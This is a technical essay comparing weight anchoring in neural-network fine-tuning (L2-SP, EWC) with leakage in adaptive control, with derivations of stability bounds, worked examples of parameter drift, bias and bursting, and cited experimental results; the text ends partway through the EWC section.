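# Anchoring fine-tuned neural networks to their pretrained weights, compared with leakage in adaptive control

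## Background: controllers that adapt, networks that are fine-tuned, and why both are held near a starting point

Anchoring is any training penalty or decay that pulls a neural network's weights toward a stored set of weights, usually the ones the network had before the current round of training. Practitioners use it to teach a model a new task without changing much else. Control engineers add a term of the same form, called leakage or sigma-modification, to controllers that adjust themselves while they run. Under stated conditions, leakage provably keeps both the controller's parameters and the error of the controlled machine bounded. Whether a similar guarantee holds for the behaviour of an anchored model depends on details of both fields.

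### Controllers that adapt

A controller turns measurements into commands, for instance a drone's height into motor thrust. An ordinary controller uses constants chosen in advance for a machine with known properties, and it performs badly when those properties change. *Adaptive Control* (Landau, Lozano and colleagues, 2011) defines the field as techniques that adjust a controller automatically, in real time, when the machine's parameters are unknown or vary. One of its examples is a robot arm, whose dynamics depend on the load it carries.

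A drone that picks up a parcel has the same problem. In *Design and Control of an Actively Morphing Quadrotor with Vertically Foldable Arms*, Yeh, Xu and Han (2025) built a 0.805 kg quadrotor that folds its arms to grip a box. The controller was not given the box's mass, which was 77 g, a little under a tenth of the drone's. When the drone gripped the box, it sank, and the controller raised the thrust to bring it back to its set height. When the drone released the box, it drifted upward, and the controller corrected again.

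The rule by which a controller changes its own parameters from the errors it observes is its *adaptive law*. For the drone's estimate $\hat m$ of its total mass, looking only at the vertical direction, the law is

$$\dot{\hat m} = -\frac{1}{\Gamma}\,(g + \ddot p_r)\,\Delta .$$

Here $\Delta$ is a tracking error that combines position and velocity, $g + \ddot p_r$ is the acceleration that the thrust has to supply, and $\Gamma$ is a positive constant that sets how slowly the estimate moves. If the drone hangs too low, $\Delta$ is negative, so the mass estimate rises, and the commanded thrust rises with it. (The controller also contains a disturbance observer, which estimates any unexplained force and compensates for it. The parcel flight does not separate the two mechanisms, so it is not clean evidence for the mass estimate alone.)

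Most adaptive laws have this shape. Gaudio, Gibson and colleagues (2019), in *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning*, write the standard one as

$$\dot\theta = -\gamma\,\phi\,e ,$$

where $\theta$ is the list of adjustable parameters, $\phi$ the measured signals that those parameters multiply, $e$ the difference between the actual and the wanted output, and $\gamma$ a gain. When the output is simply $\theta^{\top}\phi$, the product $\phi e$ is the gradient of $\tfrac12 e^2$, so the law is plain gradient descent on the squared error. When the error reaches the sensor only after passing through the machine's own dynamics, the same formula still works for a certain class of systems, but the justification comes from a stability proof and no longer from the gradient.

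This distinction caused problems in adaptive control. The first such law, the "MIT rule" of 1958, followed only the gradient, and *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) recounts that it could go unstable when the adjustment lagged behind the error. In 1967 an experimental X-15 aircraft crashed while flying with an adaptive controller tuned by heuristics, and *Regret Analysis* (Gibson and Acharya, 2025) describes the decades of work on robustness that followed. By the early 1980s it was clear that even laws with stability proofs could fail once a bounded disturbance or unmodelled dynamics entered the loop.

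A typical failure is *parameter drift*, in which disturbances rather than useful error make the parameters grow without limit. The update $-\gamma\phi e$ does not distinguish an error that better parameters would remove from one that is only sensor noise. *Performance-based Adaptation Termination for Preventing Parameter Drift in Adaptive Vibration Suppression* (Paredes Salazar and Goel, 2026) reports a gradual version on a cantilever beam. After damping the vibration, the controller kept adapting to signals that now carried little information, and it slowly lost some of the damping it had achieved.

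Leakage is the remedy of interest here, and according to *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control* (2024) it is the most popular one. It adds a second term to the law:

$$\dot\theta = -\gamma\,\phi\,e \;-\; \sigma(\theta-\theta_0), \qquad \sigma>0 .$$

The values $\theta_0$ are the *nominal parameters*, often zero or a prior design estimate. For the drone, the natural choice would be its unladen mass of 0.805 kg. The law of Yeh and colleagues uses a dead zone, another standard remedy, instead of leakage. In the dead zone, $\Delta$ is exactly zero while the error is small, so small noise cannot change the estimate.

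The strength of the pull toward the starting parameters matters as well as its form. Paredes Salazar and Goel minimise an objective that includes the squared distance from those parameters. The distance term has a fixed weight, but the sum of error terms grows with every sample, so the distance term's share of the total shrinks. This may be part of why it did not prevent the drift.

### Networks that are fine-tuned

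A neural network is a function $\hat y = f(x,\theta)$ from an input $x$ to an output $\hat y$, with a long list of adjustable numbers $\theta$, the *weights*. A large language model has billions of them, and its output is a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. Training needs a *loss* $L(\theta)$, a single number that is high when the outputs on the training examples are bad. One *gradient step* moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

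$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_k),$$

with $\eta$ the learning rate. *Pretraining* repeats this step an enormous number of times on broad data. *Fine-tuning* continues from the pretrained weights on a smaller set of examples for a particular purpose, say, answering questions about tax.

Fine-tuning can leave the original weights unchanged. *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation) keeps a weight matrix $W$ fixed and learns an addition $BA$, where $B$ is tall and thin and $A$ is short and wide. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-8 addition to it has 65,536 adjustable numbers. The usual initialisation makes $BA$ zero, so training starts exactly at the pretrained model. The low rank restricts the directions in which the matrix can change, but not how far it can move from its pretrained values.

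Anchoring is meant to limit *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses earlier abilities or behaviour when it trains on something new. The tax data contain no French and no requests for help with malware, so the training loss doesn't measure what the gradient steps do to the model's French or to its refusals. Anchoring adds a pull toward *reference weights* $\theta_{\text{ref}}$, usually the pretrained or last approved ones. The coefficient on the penalty is the *anchor strength*, $\lambda$. Three variants are common. L2-SP penalises the squared distance from the pretrained "starting point". Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) also penalises squared distance, but scales each parameter's contribution by that parameter's estimated importance for earlier tasks. Weight decay toward the starting weights builds the pull directly into the update.

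All three measure change in the weights. To say how far the *behaviour* has moved one has to compare outputs, and the usual yardstick is the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Take a request to which a model can respond in only two ways, by refusing (probability $p$ before fine-tuning, $q$ after) or by complying. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

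If the refusal probability falls from 0.90 to 0.85, the divergence is about 0.011. If it falls from 0.90 to 0.50, the divergence is about 0.37. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It is not symmetric, since going from 0.50 to 0.90 gives about 0.51.

A *function-space distance* is a difference of this sort between the outputs of two models on a stated set of inputs, commonly averaged over the set. The result depends on which inputs are chosen, and an average can hide a large change on a few of them. If the probability of refusal falls from 0.90 to 0.50 on one prompt in a thousand and nothing else changes, the average divergence is only 0.00037.

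### One update rule in two fields

With a squared-distance penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}}\|^2$ added to the loss, the gradient step becomes

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\left[\nabla L(\theta_k) + \lambda(\theta_k-\theta_{\text{ref}})\right].$$

This is the leaky adaptive law in discrete time, with one term that follows the error and another that pulls toward stored values. Gaudio and colleagues compare the adaptive law with sigma-modification to gradient descent on a loss with squared-norm regularisation (the "ridge" penalty of statistics). They observe that for $\theta_0=0$ the extra terms coincide, since the gradient of $\tfrac12\|\theta\|^2$ is $\theta$. The match extends to a non-zero starting point because the gradient of $\tfrac12\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$ is $\theta-\theta_0$. Annaswamy and Fradkov draw the same parallel, as do Gibson and Acharya. Annaswamy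 and Gibson also co-wrote the 2019 paper with Gaudio, so this is not independent confirmation, but the identity is simple enough that it hardly needs any.

In the fine-tuning step, the learning rate multiplies the anchor term, so $\sigma$ corresponds to $\lambda$ times the learning rate. Under plain gradient descent, two runs with the same $\lambda$ but different learning rates are pulled toward $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ at different speeds, but any point where either run converges satisfies the same condition, $\nabla L = -\lambda(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})$.

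| Adaptive controller | Fine-tuned network | Closeness of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters $\theta$ | Weights $\theta$ | Same role, but controller parameters usually enter the output linearly and most network weights do not |
| Nominal parameters $\theta_0$ | Reference weights $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ | Close; $\theta_0$ is often zero, $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ is a whole working model |
| Leakage coefficient $\sigma$ | Anchor strength $\lambda$ | Exact for plain gradient descent, up to the learning rate |
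| Disturbance | Noisy or unrepresentative training data | Loose; stability proofs assume a bound on the disturbance, and fine-tuning data seldom come with one |
| Tracking error $e$ | Task loss $L$ | Loosest |

Other remedies in adaptive control also have counterparts in machine learning. Gaudio and colleagues liken the dead zone to early stopping, which ends training once the loss on held-out data begins to rise. They liken projection, which keeps a controller's parameters inside a region chosen beforehand, to projected gradient descent.

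### Where the match is loose

Most of the difficulty comes from the difference in the last row of the table. A controller's tracking error directly measures the behaviour its owner cares about. If the drone's height error is small, the drone is close to the right height. The loss on the tax questions, however, measures only how well the network answers those questions. In the anchored update, only the anchor term relates to the network's old behaviour, and it affects that behaviour only through the weights.

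The feedback also differs. When a drone sinks, the controller measures the error and corrects it, but when a model stops refusing malware requests, the lost refusals produce no training error if the training set contains no such requests. Gibson and Acharya describe a related difference between adaptive control and online learning. In adaptive control, the signals at any moment depend on earlier parameter estimates, so one has to prove that they stay bounded, whereas in online regression the inputs don't depend on the estimates and one can reasonably assume a bound. Ordinary fine-tuning on a fixed dataset resembles online regression, while reinforcement learning, where the model trains on its own outputs, is closer to control. Fine-tuning on fixed data therefore avoids one cause of runaway, in which bad parameters produce bad signals that make the parameters worse, but it also lacks the feedback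 that would restore lost behaviour.

Gaudio and colleagues point out that an adaptive controller can have a large parameter error even when its tracking error is zero, because adaptation is driven by the tracking error and stops when that error vanishes. This is acceptable in control, where the goal is good tracking. Boffi and Slotine (2021) show in *Implicit Regularization and Momentum Algorithms in Nonlinearly Parameterized Adaptive Control and Prediction* that, of the many parameter vectors that track perfectly, the standard adaptive laws settle on the one with the smallest norm. A fine-tuned network also has many weight settings that do the new task equally well, but the choice among them matters a great deal because they can differ in everything the task loss doesn't measure. Anchoring favours a setting close to the reference weights, but this doesn't guarantee that the network will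 behave similarly to the reference network.

A proof for one system does not carry over to another just because both use the same regularisation term. Boffi and Slotine warn that naively adding explicit regularisation to an adaptive controller affects its stability and performance. The guarantee applies to the whole loop of machine, adaptive law and leakage, and must be proved for that loop.

Control engineers who put deep networks in the loop are careful about which parts they let adapt. In *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 12 minutes of flight data and froze it. In flight, a regularised adaptive law adjusted only a small set of linear coefficients that mix the network's outputs. They prove that this arrangement is stable, and the drone held its course in winds of up to 12.1 m/s. They caution that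 adapting the whole network could produce unpredictable outputs and destabilise the loop. Fine-tuning a language model usually changes weights deep inside the network, which they chose to avoid.

Leakage bounds a controller's parameters and, with them, the closed-loop error. Determining whether anchoring also bounds a network's behaviour takes two steps. The first is to use the anchor strength to derive a *weight radius*, a proven upper limit on the distance between the trained weights and the reference weights. The second is to relate the weight radius to a function-space distance on the inputs that matter. The control theorems offer no ready substitute for this second step, because they derive their bound on behaviour from the dynamics of the controlled machine, and the network has no such machine.

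## What leakage guarantees in an adaptive controller, and what it costs

The guarantee leakage provides is easiest to derive with one unknown parameter, one measured signal and one disturbance, and no machine to control.

### A parameter that drifts while its error shrinks

Suppose a sensor reads $y = \theta^*\phi + d$. The true parameter is $\theta^* = 2$, the regressor $\phi$ is a known signal that the parameter multiplies, and $d$ is a disturbance that nobody measures. An estimator predicts $\theta\phi$, so its output error is

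$$e = \theta\phi - y = (\theta-\theta^*)\phi - d ,$$

and with unit gain the standard adaptive law is $\dot\theta = -\phi e$. Now take $\theta(0)=1$ and

$$\phi = (1+t)^{-1/2}, \qquad d = \tfrac54(1+t)^{-1/4} - 2(1+t)^{-1/2}.$$

The disturbance never exceeds 0.75 in size and it fades to zero, so it looks harmless. Yet the estimate is $\theta = (1+t)^{1/4}$, which grows without limit. Substituting this into the output error gives

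$$e = \left[(1+t)^{1/4}-2\right](1+t)^{-1/2} - d = -\tfrac14(1+t)^{-1/4},$$

so $-\phi e = \tfrac14(1+t)^{-3/4}$, which is the derivative of $(1+t)^{1/4}$, as the law requires.

| Time $t$ | Regressor $\phi$ | Estimate $\theta$ (true value 2) | Output error $e$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.250 |
| 15 | 0.25 | 2 | −0.125 |
| 80 | 0.11 | 3 | −0.083 |
| 9,999 | 0.01 | 10 | −0.025 |

At $t=15$ the estimate $\theta$ is correct and the output error consists entirely of disturbance, but the adaptive law keeps raising $\theta$. Because $\phi$ shrinks faster than $\theta$ grows, the parameter error affects the output less and less. An engineer who monitored only $e$ would see steady improvement. If the disturbance stopped and $\phi$ returned to 1 at $t = 9{,}999$, the output error would jump to 8.

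The drift occurs only when the regressor is weak. If $\phi$ were held at 1, any disturbance of at most 0.75 would eventually leave a parameter error of at most 0.75, even without leakage. Control engineers use the term *excitation* for how much information the signals carry about the parameters. The textbook *Robust Adaptive Control* (Ioannou and Sun, 1996) covers such instabilities and simple modifications to counter them in its chapter on robust adaptive laws.

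The same pattern occurs in feedback loops. Karafyllis, Krstic and Aslanidis (2024), in *Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression Control for Strict-Feedback Systems*, simulated a controller with four adaptive parameters. Without leakage, the parameters stayed bounded when there was no disturbance. Under a persistent disturbance, they grew without bound, although the controller still regulated the output very well.

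### The bound, line by line

The usual reference for the origin of leakage is Ioannou and Kokotovic (1984), *Instability analysis and improvement of robustness of adaptive control*. They analysed five ways in which an adaptive controller can go unstable, parameter drift among them, and gave conditions under which a modified law rules out all five. For the scalar example, the law with leakage toward a nominal value $\theta_0$ is

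$$\dot\theta = -\phi e - \sigma(\theta-\theta_0).$$

Write $\tilde\theta = \theta-\theta^*$ for the parameter error, let $\bar d$ be an upper limit on $|d|$, and follow the quantity $V = \tfrac12\tilde\theta^2$. Since $\theta^*$ is constant,

$$\dot V = \tilde\theta\,\dot\theta = -\tilde\theta\phi\, e - \sigma\tilde\theta(\theta-\theta_0).$$

Substituting $e = \tilde\theta\phi - d$ and $\theta-\theta_0 = \tilde\theta + (\theta^*-\theta_0)$ gives

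$$\dot V = -(\tilde\theta\phi)^2 + \tilde\theta\phi\, d - \sigma\tilde\theta^2 - \sigma\tilde\theta(\theta^*-\theta_0).$$

Completing the square in the first two terms removes $\phi$:

$$-(\tilde\theta\phi)^2 + \tilde\theta\phi\, d = -\left(\tilde\theta\phi - \tfrac d2\right)^2 + \tfrac{d^2}{4} \le \tfrac{\bar d^2}{4}.$$

For the last term, the inequality $-ab \le \tfrac12a^2+\tfrac12b^2$ gives

$$-\sigma\tilde\theta(\theta^*-\theta_0) \le \tfrac\sigma2\tilde\theta^2 + \tfrac\sigma2|\theta^*-\theta_0|^2 .$$

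Adding the pieces, and using $\tfrac\sigma2\tilde\theta^2 = \sigma V$,

$$\dot V \le -\sigma V + \tfrac\sigma2|\theta^*-\theta_0|^2 + \tfrac{\bar d^2}{4}.$$

The right-hand side is negative whenever $V$ exceeds $\tfrac12|\theta^*-\theta_0|^2 + \bar d^2/(4\sigma)$. So any excess above that level dies away at rate $\sigma$ or faster, and in the limit

$$\tilde\theta^2 \le |\theta^*-\theta_0|^2 + \frac{\bar d^2}{2\sigma}.$$

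With $\sigma = 0.1$, $\theta_0 = 1$ and $\bar d = 0.75$, the squared error is at most 3.81, so the error is at most about 1.95. The error starts at 1, which is within this limit, and therefore stays within it throughout the run. Without leakage, the same derivation gives only $\dot V \le \bar d^2/4$, which does not rule out unlimited growth.

This bound isn't very loose, since a regressor held at 0.21 and a disturbance held at −0.75 make the estimate settle 1.79 below the true value. The bound also holds for any $\phi$, however weak or contrived, because completing the square eliminated $\phi$. The algebra is the same for a vector of parameters, with $\tilde\theta^{\top}\phi$ in place of $\tilde\theta\phi$, and the number of parameters does not appear in the result. The bound is centred on the unknown $\theta^*$, but a network has no single true $\theta^*$, so the corresponding bound on its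 weights has to measure distance from the reference weights.

In the drift example, the leaky estimate never exceeds 1.62 and then falls back toward 1. At $t=9{,}999$ it is about 1.01, compared with 10 without leakage. Its output error at that moment is larger in magnitude, −0.115 against −0.025, because the drifting parameter partly cancelled the disturbance. But if the disturbance stopped and $\phi$ returned to 1, the output error would be about −1 with leakage, compared with 8 without it.

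### Bias

The leak acts whether or not a disturbance is present. Set $\phi = 1$ and $d = 0$, so that the data determine the parameter exactly. The estimate comes to rest where the two pulls balance,

$$-(\theta-2) - 0.1(\theta-1) = 0, \qquad \theta = \frac{2.1}{1.1} \approx 1.909 ,$$

and stays there. The law without leakage would have reached 2. For a general constant regressor the resting point is

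$$\theta_\infty = \frac{\phi^2\theta^* + \sigma\theta_0}{\phi^2+\sigma},$$

a weighted average of the true and nominal values. At $\phi=0.1$ it is 1.09, so most of what the estimator could have learned is gone. Changing $\sigma$ trades this bias against the bound:

| $\sigma$ | Limit on the parameter error with $\bar d = 0.75$ | Resting estimate with $\phi=1$, $d=0$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.40 | 1.990 |
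| 0.1 | 1.95 | 1.909 |
| 1 | 1.13 | 1.500 |

No value of $\sigma$ brings the proven limit below $|\theta^*-\theta_0| = 1$. Getting below 1 requires a nominal value $\theta_0$ closer to $\theta^*$, and $\theta_0=2$ would also remove the bias.

Engineers have therefore looked for leaks that act only when needed. *Robust Adaptive Control* (1984), a conference paper with the same title as the later textbook, proposed switching the leak off while the parameters' size is below a chosen bound. Gibson and Acharya prove results for a discrete-time version in regression. They assume that the true parameters lie in a known bounded convex set and set $\sigma$ to zero whenever the estimate is inside it. The e-modification, which Gaudio and colleagues describe alongside the ordinary leak, multiplies the leak by the size of the output error, so the leak is zero when the error is zero.

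In the example, a switching leak with the permitted range $-0.5$ to $2.5$ lets the estimate reach exactly 2 when $\phi=1$ and $d=0$. Under the drift-inducing signals, the estimate climbs to 2.5 at about $t=38$ and stays there. The switching leak removes the bias but lets a disturbance move the estimate freely within the range.

### Bursting

A bounded parameter can still be badly wrong, and the error appears when the signals change. *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms* (Tsakalis, 1997) describes bursts as short but recurring intervals in which the errors become large even though every signal stays bounded. "Large" here means that the errors do not shrink to zero as the disturbance does.

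A disturbance $d = (\theta'-\theta^*)\phi$ makes the estimate converge to any chosen false value $\theta'$, because the sensor then reads exactly $\theta'\phi$, as it would if $\theta'$ were the true parameter. If the regressor $\phi$ is weak enough, a tiny disturbance is sufficient. With $\theta^*=2$ and $\theta'=-0.5$, a disturbance of 0.01 is enough when $\phi$ is at most 0.004. When $\phi$ then rises to 1, the output error is about 2.5. Tsakalis proves that, for a broad class of estimators confined to a known set, the worst recurring error is proportional to the distance from the true parameter to the farthest point of that set. Halving the disturbance barely reduces this error, because a weaker regressor and a longer wait produce the same burst.

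His simulated controller had two adaptive gains, which projection confined to a box. In each cycle, a weak reference signal and a disturbance of at most 0.5 drove the gains for 85 time units toward values that would make the undisturbed loop unstable. The disturbance then stopped and the reference rose for 15 time units. The output burst at the start of each 15-unit interval, and the bursts did not die out over repeated cycles. A dead zone reduced the bursts considerably but increased the typical error.

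The theorem covers estimators that find the true parameter when the data are rich and undisturbed, so it does not apply to constant leakage, which biases the estimate. In the scalar case, a disturbance of size $\delta$ can displace the leaky estimate by no more than $\delta/(2\sqrt\sigma)$, so a tiny disturbance does little harm. But constant leakage causes bursts even without a disturbance. During a long interval with $\phi=0$, the estimate decays to its nominal value $\theta_0=1$, and when $\phi$ returns to 1, the output error starts at −1 before shrinking to −0.09. This happens after every such interval. How much these bursts matter depends on how well the system works at its nominal parameters.

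### From the parameter to the machine

In the scalar example, bounded $\tilde\theta$, $\phi$ and $d$ immediately give a bounded output error, since $e = \tilde\theta\phi - d$. In a control loop the regressor comes from the machine, so the proof has to bound it too. Karafyllis and Krstic work through the simplest such loop in *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control*. In the notation used here, the machine is

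$$\dot y = \theta^* y + u + d ,$$

where $y$ should be zero, $u$ is the command, and $\theta^*=3$ makes the machine unstable on its own. The controller is

$$u = -cy - \theta y - qy^3, \qquad \dot\theta = \Gamma y^2 - \sigma\theta ,$$

with constants $c=1$, $q=0.5$ and $\Gamma=10$, and leakage toward zero. When $\sigma=0$ the estimate can only rise, and under the disturbance $2\sin(\pi t)$ it never stops rising.

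A bounded parameter is not enough here. If $\theta$ stayed at 1 it would be perfectly bounded, but without the cubic term the undisturbed machine would follow $\dot y = y$ and grow exponentially. The proof therefore has to track the machine and the parameter together, with

$$V = \tfrac12y^2 + \tfrac1{2\Gamma}\tilde\theta^2 .$$

The first term contributes $-\tilde\theta y^2$ to $\dot V$ and the second contributes $+\tilde\theta y^2$. They cancel because the unknown parameter enters the machine linearly and the adaptive law has the matching form. What remains is

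$$\dot V \le -\min(c,\sigma)\,V + \frac{\sigma}{2\Gamma}(\theta^*)^2 + \frac{\bar d^2}{2c},$$

which bounds $y$ and $\tilde\theta$ at once. Gaudio and colleagues give the general form, a Lyapunov function (an energy-like quantity such as $V$) that contains both the parameter error and the tracking error. As they note, plain regression needs only the parameter part. Leakage toward a non-zero nominal value also has such proofs. One in *Estimated optimality and robustness of nonlinear adaptive control systems under bounded disturbances* (2025) shows that the state of a linear system with bounded disturbances eventually enters and stays in a bounded region, using a controller design based on passivity, roughly the property that a system cannot generate energy.

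Leakage also makes the machine's output less accurate. With $\sigma=0.5$ and no disturbance, the inequality guarantees that $|y|$ is eventually below 0.95. Karafyllis and Krstic derive the actual resting points, which lie at $y \approx \pm0.31$, whereas the law without leakage brings $y$ to zero. Holding $y$ at zero requires $\theta$ to stay above 2, but at $y=0$ nothing opposes the leak, so $\theta$ decays. The loop settles where the error in $y$ is just large enough to stop this decay. Having $\theta$ leak toward a nominal value above 2 would remove the offset, but choosing that value requires knowing roughly what $\theta^*$ is. Karafyllis and Krstic consider this dependence on the unknown parameter the main weakness of leakage, since the designer cannot compute the offset in advance.

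### What the proofs assume

The parameter bound rests on four assumptions, and the bound on the machine adds a fifth.

1. **The output error is linear in the parameter error.** Completing the square relied on $e = \tilde\theta\phi - d$. Most network weights do not enter the output this way.
2. **A fixed true parameter exists.** If $\theta^*$ moves, $\dot V$ gains a term $-\tilde\theta\,\dot\theta^*$, and the bound grows with the speed of the movement.
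3. **The disturbance has a finite limit.** Boundedness needs only that $\bar d$ exists. To put a number on the bound, the designer must know $\bar d$ and an upper limit on $|\theta^*-\theta_0|$.
4. **Adaptation is continuous, or its steps are small enough.** With $\phi=1$ and $\sigma=0.1$, a discrete update with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the resting point by $1-1.1\eta$ at each step, so it diverges for $\eta$ above about 1.82 in spite of the leak. The discrete-time proof by Gibson and Acharya restricts the learning rate for this reason.
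5. **The machine has the structure that the proof uses.** The cancellation above fails if the real machine has dynamics that the model omits. Ioannou and Kokotovic treat that case, and their guarantee then covers only starting conditions within a region around the desired state. The region grows as the omitted dynamics get faster, and it becomes the whole space only in the limit of infinitely fast ones.

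## Choosing the anchor: reference weights, importance weights and update rule

In the scalar estimator, leakage had two settings, the coefficient $\sigma$ and the nominal value $\theta_0$. An anchored network has both for every weight, and its optimiser may rescale the pull before applying it. The designer therefore has to decide whether all weights share the same coefficient, how the pull enters the update, and whether the reference weights stay fixed between rounds of training.

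### One strength for all weights

Ordinary weight decay pulls every weight toward zero. For a pretrained network, that is a pull away from the weights that made pretraining worthwhile. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, objected to this practice in image classification and proposed L2-SP instead:

$$L(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\theta_S-\theta_{\text{ref}}\|^2 + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\|\theta_N\|^2 .$$

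Here $\theta_S$ are the weights that the new network shares with the pretrained one, and $\theta_N$ are the weights of a new output layer. For example, a network that sorts photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories needs a new last layer to sort dogs into 120 breeds. The new layer starts from random values, so it has no meaningful reference, and L2-SP pulls it toward zero. In cross-validation, $\beta=0.01$ was consistently best, while the best $\lambda$ differed between tasks. A language model usually keeps its output layer during fine-tuning, in which case the $\beta$ term disappears.

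The experiments used ResNets, a family of convolutional networks, pretrained on either ImageNet (objects) or Places 365 (scenes). After fine-tuning on a small dataset, Li and colleagues also restored the original output layer without retraining it and measured how much accuracy the network had lost on its source task.

| New task | Accuracy with decay toward zero | Accuracy with L2-SP | Source accuracy lost with decay toward zero | Source accuracy lost with L2-SP |
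|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor scenes | 79.6% | 84.2% | 24.1 points | 5.3 points |
| Dog breeds | 81.4% | 85.1% | 14.1 points | 4.7 points |
| Caltech objects, 30 images per class | 81.5% | 83.5% | 15.4 points | 4.2 points |
| Caltech objects, 60 images per class | 85.3% | 86.4% | 16.9 points | 3.6 points |

L2-SP was more accurate than weight decay toward zero on both the new task and the source task, and its advantage on the new task was larger when there were fewer training images. But the source-task results include no run without a penalty, so some of the accuracy L2-SP retained may come from removing the decay toward zero rather than from adding the anchor.

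Li and colleagues also worked out where L2-SP comes to rest when the new task's loss is roughly quadratic around its minimum $\theta^*$. Along a direction in which the loss has curvature $h$,

$$\theta = \frac{h\,\theta^* + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{ref}}}{h+\lambda}.$$

This is the resting point of the leaky estimator, with $h$ in place of $\phi^2$ and $\lambda$ in place of $\sigma$. With $\lambda=0.01$, the weights move 99% of the way to the new optimum along a direction of curvature 1, but only 1% of the way along a direction of curvature 0.0001. The anchor therefore acts mainly in directions that hardly affect the new loss. These directions may or may not affect the old behaviour, because $h$ is the curvature of the new loss only.

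The formula also implies the same bias as in adaptive control. If a good solution for the new task lies far from the reference, the anchor keeps the network away from it. Li, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Hyperparameters for Fine-Tuning*, tested this by extending the comparison to tasks less like ImageNet and giving both penalties the same hyperparameter search. On dog breeds, whose photographs come from ImageNet, L2-SP cut the error from 16.8% to 13.9%. It cut the error by only 0.2 to 0.5 points on birds, cars and flowers, and raised it by 0.3 points on aircraft. Similarity to ImageNet does not fully explain these differences, since the error also fell by only 0.5 points on the Caltech objects, which resemble ImageNet.

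Their paper suggests another reason for L2-SP's success. Many image networks contain batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs to a standard range, so multiplying the preceding weights by a constant leaves the function unchanged. A gradient step of a given size turns a short weight vector further than a long one, so decay toward zero, which shortens the weights, acts like a higher learning rate. L2-SP keeps the weights at about their original length. Since tasks similar to the pretraining task do better with low learning rates, some of L2-SP's advantage may come from avoiding this increase. In their dog-breed run, the distance from the reference grew quickly and then levelled off, which also makes closeness to the reference a less obvious explanation.

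Plested, Shen and Gedeon (2021), in *Rethinking binary hyperparameters for deep transfer learning for image classification*, found that the anchor lowered accuracy on cars (94.6% to 94.4%) and aircraft (93.8% to 93.3%) and raised it on Caltech objects (83.7% to 84.5%) and textures (77.3% to 78.3%). These differences are small, and on textures the standard deviation between runs without the anchor was 0.7 points. Still, the texture result is informative because accuracy rose even though ImageNet contains objects, not textures. Comparing two baselines, a classifier on top of the frozen pretrained layers and a network trained from scratch, did predict the outcome. Accuracy rose with the anchor where the frozen layers did better, by 16.2 points on Caltech objects and 7.8 on textures, and fell where training from scratch did better, by more than 28 points on cars and aircraft.

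An engineer can run this comparison before choosing an anchor, as a practical version of the control engineer's question about how close $\theta_0$ is to $\theta^*$. Four datasets are weak evidence for a rule, however. Plested and colleagues also recovered nearly all of the loss on cars, and slightly more than all of it on aircraft, by anchoring only the lower layers and letting the upper ones decay toward zero.

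Boursier and Flammarion (2026) used L2-SP as a baseline in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, where they fine-tuned a small network that already had 20 of the 21 features it needed. L2-SP learned the missing feature and kept the others nearly intact, about as well as the method they propose, but only when the anchor covered just the hidden layer. Anchoring the output weights too made the results much worse. The hidden weights for the new feature started close to zero, so they could turn in any direction while moving only a short distance, and the unanchored output weights could then amplify them. A partial anchor can thus allow the network to learn a new function while its anchored weights barely move. Boursier and Flammarion add that L2-SP can hinder a task that needs small but real changes to existing features.

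Restricting the anchor to some layers can also leave it with little effect. The method in *Gradient-based Fine-Tuning through Pre-trained Model Regularization* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) updates about 1% of a vision model's weights and anchors only the last layers, the input layer and the classification head. In their ablation, the anchor raised mean accuracy from 91.10% to 91.25%, a gain too small to be strong evidence of a benefit without a measure of the spread between runs.

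When the aim of anchoring is to preserve a model's behaviour, any loss of accuracy on the new task is mostly a side effect to monitor. A uniform anchor has the advantage of needing only a stored copy of the weights, with no judgement about which of them matter.

### A different strength for each weight

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) derives its penalty from Bayes' rule. Suppose a network has learned task A from data $D_A$ and now has to learn task B from data $D_B$. If the two datasets are independent given the weights,

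$$\log p(\theta\mid D_A,D_B) = \log p(D_B\mid\theta) + \log p(\theta\mid D_A) - \log p(D_B\mid D_A).$$

The first term on the right is minus the loss on task B, and the last does not depend on $\theta$. All the information about task A is in the middle term, which measures how plausible each setting of the weights is after task A.

Nobody can compute that term exactly for a large network, so EWC approximates it near $\theta_{\text{ref}}$, the point where training on task A ended. If that point is a maximum, the slope there is zero, and the leading term is quadratic. This amounts to treating $p(\theta\mid D_A)$ as a Gaussian centred on $\theta_{\text{ref}}$. EWC then estimates the curvature from the Fisher information $F$, which measures how strongly the model's output distribution responds to a small change in each weight, and keeps only the diagonal, one number $F_i$ per weight. The result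 is

$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_{\text{ref},i})^2 .$$

Taken literally, the derivation sets $\lambda$ to the ratio of the two datasets' sizes if $L_B$ is an average over examples. In practice, engineers tune $\lambda$.

The gradient of the penalty for weight $i$ is $\lambda F_i(\theta_i-\theta_{\text{ref},i})$, so EWC is leakage with a separate coefficient $\sigma_i=\lambda F_i$ for each parameter. The leakage proof goes through with separate coefficients, but the limit on the parameter error becomes

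$$\|\tilde\theta\|^2 \le \frac{1}{\sigma_{\min}}\left[\sum_i\sigma_i(\theta^*_i-\theta_{0,i})^2+\frac{\bar d^2}{2}\right].$$

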